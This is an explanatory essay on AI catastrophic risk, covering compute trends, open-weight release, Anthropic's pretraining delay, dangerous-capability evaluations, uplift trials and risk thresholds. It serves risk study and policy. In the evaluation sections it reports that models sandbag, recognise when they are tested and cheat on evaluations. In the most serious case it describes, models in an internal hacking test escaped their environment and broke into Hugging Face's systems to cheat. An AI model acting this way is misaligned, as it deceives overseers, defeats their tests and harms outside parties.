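At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 2.8 × 10^24, or one thirty-sixth as many, in two years. Chips get cheaper too. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing an AI chip provides per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.4 million in two years.

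The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues could estimate *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. They also had to assume that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs.

The example of 10^26 operations is close to what leading companies use. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that this weakens international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough to train frontier models. Laws that single out models by training compute have a similar problem. Another commenter replied that the strongest Claude models may still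 have used more.

If the number of capable developers started at ten and doubled every year, and each had a 5% chance per year of building a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such system within three years would be 97%, compared with 79% if the number stayed at ten.

But Pilz and colleagues also argue that the same improvements that let small developers catch up with last year's models let the biggest spenders build better ones, so dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at a few rich companies. For a while, governments could then watch those companies closely, and the companies could use their stronger models to build defences. This period may be short, since the ten best models were roughly four months of progress apart, according to figures from Ho and colleagues.

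### What open release adds

Training a model is expensive, but anyone can download an open-weight model without paying for its training. Pilz and colleagues call the release of a model's parameters "irreversible proliferation". A single developer's decision to release a model also affects everybody. If nine of ten companies with equally dangerous models keep theirs on their own servers but the tenth releases its weights, a criminal can download them.

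People can then build on what they download. A group that could never perform 2.8 × 10^24 operations may well have enough computing power to retrain a finished model, which takes far fewer. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their small filtered models, the longest run took less than a day.

Most published models are not capable enough to do severe harm, and defenders can download them too, so open release is not dangerous in general. But it limits how long other developers' caution can help. Kapoor and Narayanan say that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If that remains true, anybody will be able to run a model with a given dangerous capability within months of the first closed model that has it, unless every developer of open models holds back.

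### Four ways to avoid catastrophe

Building a very powerful system would not automatically lead to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues start from a simple argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then list four "survival stories", each of which makes one of those premises false.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful systems.
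- Cultural plateau, or social prohibition: humanity bans the research that would produce them.
- Alignment: such systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect them and shut them down.

Only the two plateaus prevent the dangerous capability from existing. In the alignment story, a system has the capability but not the propensity to use it against people. In the oversight story, it has both, but safeguards hold. A company could therefore believe that humanity will be fine and still expect to build a system with a capability that meets the definition of dangerous.

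A technical plateau is still possible, but it looks much less likely after 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress had been "drastically fast" since about the summer. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a plateau would also have to come early to prevent danger, because millions of roughly human-level systems could threaten humanity even without superintelligence.

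Prohibition has gained some support. In 2024 Amodei told an interviewer that there was no emergency that would make companies put safety ahead of profit. The September 2026 essay called on the whole industry to slow down. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously backed it, and the White House pushed back.

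Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the likelier routes to a ban, particularly if AI clearly caused the accident and no small fix would have prevented it. The September essay partly fits this pattern. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) identifies the incident behind the essay as OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the incident led to calls for a slower pace, not a ban, and Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Accidents also don't reliably lead to bans. People keep buying bigger cars even though cars kill over a million people a year.

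Alignment has a lower bar than it might seem, because systems only have to be indifferent to humanity's destruction. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that even this indifference would last, because companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors. If a system cared only about obscure mathematics, its developers would build a more useful one. Newer models behave better in tests, which is encouraging, but in November 2026 Anthropic decided that its alignment work was not yet good enough for its next model. Alignment also does little about misuse, because a system with no hostile goals of its own could still help a terrorist.

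Oversight must work almost perfectly to protect humanity for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider. A 0.1% yearly chance of disaster adds up to about 95% over 3,000 years, but only 3% over 30. Much of their pessimism about oversight therefore comes from the time frame, and a regulator planning for the next decade can reasonably be more hopeful. They also argue that no safe state is stable, because developers who have a safe system will use its safety margin to build a more powerful one. Pachocki proposes to break this pattern by requiring better monitoring before the next increase in power.

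To estimate the overall danger, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every story has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6%. It falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. The overall estimate is therefore very sensitive to modest disagreements about each story.

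The failures are also likely to be connected. A race that makes a ban impossible would leave less time for alignment and oversight too. If a ban had no chance and the race cut the chances that alignment and oversight succeed from 50% to 25% each, the chance of destruction would rise from about 6% to 28%.

### One company's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

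This is good evidence that a leading company can choose to hold back while its rivals keep going, though it would be stronger if outsiders could check it. One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick.

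Anthropic's six-week delay will do very little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a median estimate of two to three days from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks the figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its research during the six weeks, so most progress toward the next model continues. The estimate comes from a simulation with a lot of uncertainty and measures only the delay in capabilities. It doesn't include the security benefit if Anthropic uses the time to make its model harder to steal.

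According to Downes, Anthropic had already said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. In the table's invented figures, too, the yearly chance of a dangerous system falls only from 40% to 37% when one developer in ten stops completely.

A company's restraint could matter more if others copied it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top" and says it works partly through hiring, because companies become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic instead. This seems plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research, but less so for a long pause, because a rival that doesn't join in gains an advantage.

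Broader measures have longer estimated delays. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

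Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move most of their computing away from research that makes models more capable and towards customers and safety work. Independent auditors would check how each company used its computers, so that a company could slow down without having to take its rivals' word that they were doing the same. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would gain about a year, which they think is probably too little. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

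### A forecast about institutions

In the November essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and societies do, and that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The same objection applies to the argument from competition. Laws can't change the fact that repairing a software flaw takes the same knowledge as exploiting it, but they can change how many developers may train the most powerful models and how carefully those developers have to test them. "Someone will build it" is therefore a forecast that depends on institutions, and it may well be right if they stay as they are.

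Under the formula, any constant yearly chance adds up to near certainty over time, but the chance could fall. If the 40% yearly chance for the ten developers halved every year, to 20%, 10% and so on, the chance of a dangerous system ever appearing would be about 61%, which is still very high. But falling costs bring in new developers. If their number doubled each year, each one's chance of building a dangerous system would have to fall by about three quarters a year to keep the total on that path.

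## What tests can show about dangerous capabilities

Companies and governments have to recognize a dangerous system before they can guard it properly or keep it off the market. They mostly rely on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under controlled conditions. These tests are good at showing that a model has a skill and much worse at showing that it lacks one. In 2025, several companies therefore put stronger safeguards on models they had not shown to be dangerous.

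### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts from a threat scenario, which describes who wants to do harm and how they would do it. For example, a small criminal gang with little technical skill might want to lock a hospital out of its patient records and demand a ransom. The gang would have to get into the hospital's network, find the records, lock them and collect the money without getting caught.

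The testers can't attack a real hospital, so they pick one stage of the plan and build a task to stand in for it. They might set up a simulated network of 20 computers, leave a flaw in one and hide a file on another. Retrieving the file is roughly equivalent to finding the records.

Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They may use a version without safety training, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They give it hacking tools and plenty of time, rewrite instructions that confuse it, and sometimes train it further on similar problems. The score might be the share of attempts that succeed, say 30 out of 100.

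The last step, from the score to real-world harm, is the weakest. A hospital may have security staff who would notice an intruder, and the simulated network has none. The task doesn't include collecting the ransom. The gang may also be worse than professional testers at getting useful work out of the model. But the real network may have an easier way in that the testers never thought of.

Knowledge tests take much less work to run and repeat, because they only ask a model questions, often multiple-choice ones. But a knowledgeable model may still refuse to help. Jin and colleagues found that models ranked almost identically on hazardous knowledge and general science. They also measured how well the models resisted persistent attempts to talk them into helping, and how usable their harmful answers were when they did help. Hazardous knowledge, resistance and usability were only weakly to moderately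 correlated across models (0.33 to 0.56). Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, so a regulator who ranked them by knowledge alone would have learned little about which ones would help a criminal.

Agent tasks, like the one with the simulated network, test whether a model can combine its skills over many steps and recover from mistakes. Uplift trials compare a group of people working with an AI model to a group working without it, and the difference in their results is the uplift. These trials most closely resemble the original threat scenario, but they are slow and expensive.

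### Distance to harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses an analogy to show what a test score leaves out. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate that somebody has to reach by ladder. The rungs are the person's expertise, money, materials, staff and access. AI can add some missing rungs, but those still missing matter as much as those it adds. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is for that person to achieve, not how bad it would be.

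A model's test score is the same whoever uses it, but how much the model helps depends on what the user already has. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model can meet three of them, all for technical advice. A novice who already meets two would then meet five, still far short of ten. A laboratory that meets seven and lacks only this advice would then meet all ten. A state weapons programme that already meets all ten would gain nothing except perhaps some speed.

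In one biology project, researchers used AI models trained on genetic data to design thousands of candidate viruses of a type that kills bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the new ability could help a well-equipped laboratory a good deal but would hardly help a beginner. The physical requirements for nuclear weapons are even harder to meet, since advice can't provide enriched uranium. Causing harm through software takes few physical steps, and a model can sometimes do most of the work by itself.

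CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Under this definition, danger depends partly on who has the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want, so testers can't reach a single verdict for each model. CSIS wants them to compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can each accomplish with and without the model. That would require several uplift trials per model, and even one is a large undertaking.

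### Beginners in a laboratory

For the largest such trial in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without human guidance, on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

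The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Success rate with AI divided by rate without |
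|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five together | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Too few people finished for the first row to prove that AI doesn't help. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The interval includes both AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

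The last row is more favourable to AI, but it deserves less weight because the researchers decided on that analysis after the trial. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all with a typical task. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group reached the step. The models seem to have helped beginners get started and make more progress, but did not reliably help them finish.

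Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that hands-on technique may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, and that beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although heavier users did no better at growing cells.

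Another study had a much more alarming result: according to CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for one kind of virus work, compared with people who had only the internet. Because odds differ from probabilities, this would raise a 10% chance of success to about 34%, or a 50% chance to about 82%. That is still a big effect, but it concerns only a written plan. The laboratory trial suggests that many people who could write a plan could not carry it out.

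*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also tested only work that people can do at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds worked on longer programming tasks, typically one each. Studies like this are cheaper than a laboratory trial and can cover more subjects, but they can't measure hands-on work.

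The laboratory trial was easier than a real attack in some respects and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks and hire help, and they would now have better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

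### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model breaks into the simulated network once, it can break into that network. If it fails 100 times, the conclusion is much less definite. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, and the highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

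(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03.

A model with no successes in 100 attempts could therefore still have a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, a gang that ran it 1,000 times would expect about 30 successes. The highest plausible success rate after a run of failures is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row. That many attempts is feasible for a short quiz, but hardly for a task that takes a model all day.

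The calculation also covers only one set of instructions and tools. All 100 attempts might fail for the same trivial reason, such as a missing program. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. More attempts with the original tools would have made the 5% figure more precise, but would not have shown how much better the model could do with other tools.

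Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises that arguments for a model's safety often rely on. The first is that if a model doesn't show a capability in tests, it probably can't cause harm with it. For misuse, this can hold if testers are better than attackers at eliciting the model's abilities. Testers have some advantages because they can use a version without safety training, or train the model specifically for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs this way, but perhaps not a hostile state. Attackers can use the same methods if the model's weights are public.

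The premise is weaker for misalignment. A misaligned model might use abilities that testers failed to draw out, or deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training can force a model to show skills that people already understand, but nobody has training examples of attacks that humans haven't discovered. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In November 2026, *Notes* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests.

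The second premise is that testers will see weaker "precursor" capabilities before the dangerous ones appear. That gives them time to react only if the gap between the two is wide enough. Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and a company tests its models every six. The length then grows almost threefold between tests. If the warning sign is completing a two-hour task and the dangerous task takes five hours, the company's models can fail both in January and pass both in July. Better tools could also give a model both abilities on the same day.

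If a model fails at tasks far easier than a dangerous one, no matter how much help testers give it, they have good reason to think the dangerous task is beyond it. Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do is therefore too pessimistic in practice for weak models. They also think later models may rely less on special tools, which would narrow the gap between a model's first score and its best one. Ruling out a capability becomes difficult when a model can do nearly everything short of the dangerous task.

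Even a passing score proves a capability only if the model did the task. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models have started to cheat more on their evaluations. In the most serious known case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models taking an internal hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Their score therefore didn't measure their hacking skill, although the break-in was better evidence of that skill than the test would have been. The break-in also illustrated Barnett and Thiergart's point, made two years earlier, that testing a model after training may be too late if it can do harm while still inside the company.

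### Dangerous until shown otherwise

The difficulty of ruling out dangerous capabilities became a practical problem for biology in 2025. That February, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that models were reaching the top of the knowledge tests that Anthropic and OpenAI used. High scores did not prove that the models were dangerous, but the companies would need another way to show that they weren't. Buck Shlegeris, who researches evaluations, predicted that "inability arguments", which hold that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, would fail within a year.

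The prediction was largely right for biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections than its earlier models had. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and then to GPT-5. Google DeepMind took similar precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the companies could neither prove that these models posed a biological weapons risk nor rule it out. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons.

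These decisions changed what it means for a company to treat a model as dangerous. Previously, it would have meant that testers had seen the model do something dangerous. Now it can also mean that the model may have a dangerous capability and the company will act as if it does until someone shows otherwise, which shifts the burden of proof to those who deny the danger.

There is a good case for presuming that a model is dangerous, because an unnecessary filter gets in the way of some legitimate biologists, while a missing one could help somebody start an epidemic. But this presumption is much less informative than a test result showing that the model is dangerous. Two models can get the same stricter protections even though one would help a terrorist a great deal and the other hardly at all.

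The claim that capable AI is inevitably dangerous is much easier to defend if "dangerous" includes every model that testers can't clear, because clearing a model gets harder as its abilities grow. But the claim would then be true partly because of the limits of testing, and someone who accepted it still wouldn't know whether any particular model could help cause severe harm.

Hong and colleagues' trial is an unusual check on the 2025 presumption, because its participants used models from the Claude Opus 4 series and, from 7 August, GPT-5. The beginners did not do noticeably better at the core tasks, so the companies may have been too pessimistic about novices working alone. But the trial was too small to rule out that the models help novices. At the success rates it found, it would have needed roughly 600 participants, about four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling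 of the odds of success. The results also appeared six months after the last session, by which time companies had released newer models. If rebutting the presumption takes a year and several hundred volunteers, newer models will usually have replaced the one tested before the results are available.

### Tests that models outgrow

Measurement has since become difficult in other fields too. METR is best known for estimating "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR gives models tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that can be written as

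P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

This works well when a model passes the short tasks and fails the long ones. If it passes nearly everything, its horizon lies beyond the longest task, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, if the longest tasks take eight hours and a model completes 90% of them, its estimated horizon is 72 hours with β = 1 but only 24 hours with β = 2. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

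The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but then someone has to measure how long they take people. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single model's horizon, which is a problem for a company that has to decide about a single model.

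METR's next update, in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It examined skills that matter for automating AI research and concluded that these were also getting harder to measure. The best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year, so a set of tasks that is much too long for today's models can be too short to test new ones within months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

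METR also added tasks that require judgment and have no answer a computer can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that the best result on the design task, from Claude Opus 5.5, was borderline, whereas every model had clearly fallen short a year earlier.

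Models' weak judgment is somewhat reassuring, because a long attack also involves decisions that nobody can check immediately, such as which target to choose and when to change plans. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve at them, and its staff have to read and score the work themselves.

Tests with checkable answers may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original set. Faisal describes an analysis in which the author and investor Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time. Naam's figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. The laboratory trial found a similar gap between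 good test scores and modest practical help. A score can therefore overstate how well a model does real work while still understating what it could do with better tools.

Testers can recover some of the lost precision. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) rescored published results from eight sets of tests and found that much of the problem came from reducing each attempt to a pass or a fail. On one set, the ten best AI agents tied when the pass mark was the median human's result, although their contest scores differed. When Hu reran another set, models that had tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that pass-or-fail scoring left out. Testers could record how far a model gets and how quickly, as Hong and colleagues did with their intermediate steps. That would help them notice when a model is getting close to a dangerous skill, though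 they would still have to decide how much progress is too much.

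## Danger as expected harm and as added risk

How much progress is too much depends on how much harm it would lead to, which a test score does not measure. Some researchers therefore treat danger as expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage and a 50% chance of causing $100 million. Its expected harm is $100 million plus $50 million, or $150 million a year.

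*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, adopts this definition. It concludes that risk can change with the data, the computing power or the conditions of use, and so does not belong to a model alone. By this measure, the flaw-finding model on the offline machines is much less dangerous than its identical public copy.

### Setting the limit first

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability that requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is the probability and severity of harm that people are willing to accept. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers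 a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues would set the risk threshold first and use it to work out the capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept $100 million a year of extra damage from cyberattacks. Analysts then trace how particular abilities could lead to attacks. If they estimate that a model able to break into small firms' networks would add $30 million, and one able to break into well-defended networks would add $400 million, the capability threshold belongs between those two levels of ability.

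A company that starts with a capability, rather than a limit on risk, cannot know whether its threshold keeps the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if few attackers can get the model. A company that sets thresholds separately for each field may also allow much more risk in one than in another, which is easier to notice when both risks are measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

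The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest countering this by having separate assessors estimate separate stages of an attack. They conclude that companies should still base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds to help set them.

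Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that many thresholds for cyberattacks still relied only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and were only weakly tied to evidence. They propose using Bayesian networks, which connect the probabilities of separate events and update them as evidence arrives.

### Counting the harm that AI adds

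A more complete attempt came in July 2026 from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They wanted minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For misuse, they estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, *N*, by the probability that an attempt succeeds, *P*, and the harm from each success, *h*. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it:

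added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, 2% succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so the expected harm is $450 million and AI has added $250 million. Of this, $150 million comes from the 500 new attempts and $100 million from the higher success rate of the original 1,000.

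The last step adjusts the added harm for how the company releases the model. The paper sets public access through a company's servers at 1 and gives every other kind of release a multiplier relative to that. If the $250 million assumes public access, the paper's multipliers give these results:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $500 million |
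| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $250 million |
| The same, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $112.5 million to $150 million |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $250,000 to $22.5 million |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | About 0 |

The ranges depend on who is attacking. An unskilled criminal would rarely pass a company's identity checks, but a hostile state could pose as a legitimate customer, so vetting works much less well against states. According to the figures, filters work best against the most skilled attackers, which is more surprising because those attackers would presumably be best at getting round them. Anterola and colleagues describe all the multipliers as their own uncited estimates, which audits of real safeguards would have to replace.

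### Results for cyberattacks, biology and AI research

The calculation for cyberattacks starts from an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By this calculation, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Limiting access to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to about $0.3 billion, below the $1 billion reference point borrowed from American state laws. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

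These totals could be wrong in either direction. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, which probably makes the total too high. But it also counts only new attacks and assumes that existing criminals wouldn't improve with the same tools, which lowers the total. In the invented example, counting only new attacks would give $150 million of added harm instead of $250 million. If existing attackers improved as much as the new ones wherever the paper predicts that AI will raise success rates, the total would be about $164 billion. The conclusion about public access is more reliable than the totals because the added harm stays above $1 billion across the whole range of damage estimates.

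The paper's provisional threshold for cyber risk uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses the threshold if it can complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10, while the earlier models listed in the paper completed none. The lower end of a confidence interval for the rate must be above zero, which is meant to prevent a model from crossing the threshold through one lucky run. But with the kind of interval the paper specifies, a single success is always enough to cross it. One success in ten attempts, for example, puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Requiring a minimum rate, such as 5%, would avoid this problem.

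This threshold also does not come from the harm calculation in the way Koessler and colleagues recommend. By the paper's figures, public access to a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $50 billion a year in harm, mostly through phishing and other common crimes. A regulator who applied the $1 billion limit literally would have to set the capability threshold much lower. Anterola and colleagues say their threshold would stand even if the harm figures changed, because it marks the point at which models first became able to carry out a whole attack.

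The paper sets no threshold for biology because it found too little evidence. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare in modern times for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against real outcomes. An attacker also has to succeed at every stage, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI raised the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100% and changed nothing else, the overall chance would double, but it would still be tiny if the laboratory stages were very hard. The paper found no test that covers every stage, has outside validation and is still hard enough for the best models. It says a future threshold would need, above all, evidence that AI helps with the hands-on stages.

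For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the pace of AI progress rather than on an estimate of harm. They would require stronger safeguards when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times its earlier rate for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, like the one Ho and colleagues developed. On Anthropic's version, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, compared with about 16 in the earlier period. The rate was therefore 2.7 times the earlier one, well below the fivefold threshold.

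Faster progress leaves less time to prepare defences, but the speed of progress does not measure harm. The measure also covers past progress, and Mythos Preview could not have contributed to progress made before it existed. So of the three fields, only cyber risk has a full estimate of expected harm.

### A small chance of a million deaths

Expected harm can be the same for very different situations. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, the same as a product that is certain to kill 100 people every year. There is a good argument for treating them alike. A death in an ordinary accident matters as much as a death in a catastrophe, and a regulator who spends ten times as much per expected death on catastrophes will save fewer lives on average.

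But regulators can learn from 100 deaths a year. The deaths appear in records, investigators look for the cause, and somebody can fix or withdraw the product. With the rare catastrophe, there is a 99.9% chance that ten years will pass without any sign of the danger. If the real probability were ten times higher, a quiet decade would still be 99% likely, so experience would not reveal the underestimate until it was too late.

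The estimate for the catastrophe is also much less reliable. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for rare events with little history. Suppose an assessor thinks that yearly chances of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally plausible. These imply 10, 100 and 1,000 expected deaths a year, which average 370. A regulator who used only the middle estimate would understate the expected harm by almost a factor of four.

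A million deaths at once might also stop hospitals and governments from working, which would cause further deaths that the number leaves out. This is a reason to include those later deaths in the estimate of harm, which the method allows. But the method cannot make up for the loss of any chance to learn from the first disaster.

Many regulators already treat large disasters separately. Koessler and colleagues describe diagrams that plot the number of deaths in an event against the frequency of such events, with a limit on the frequency for each number of deaths. These limits vary enormously. For an event that kills 1,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations is 100,000 times stricter, at 1 in a billion.

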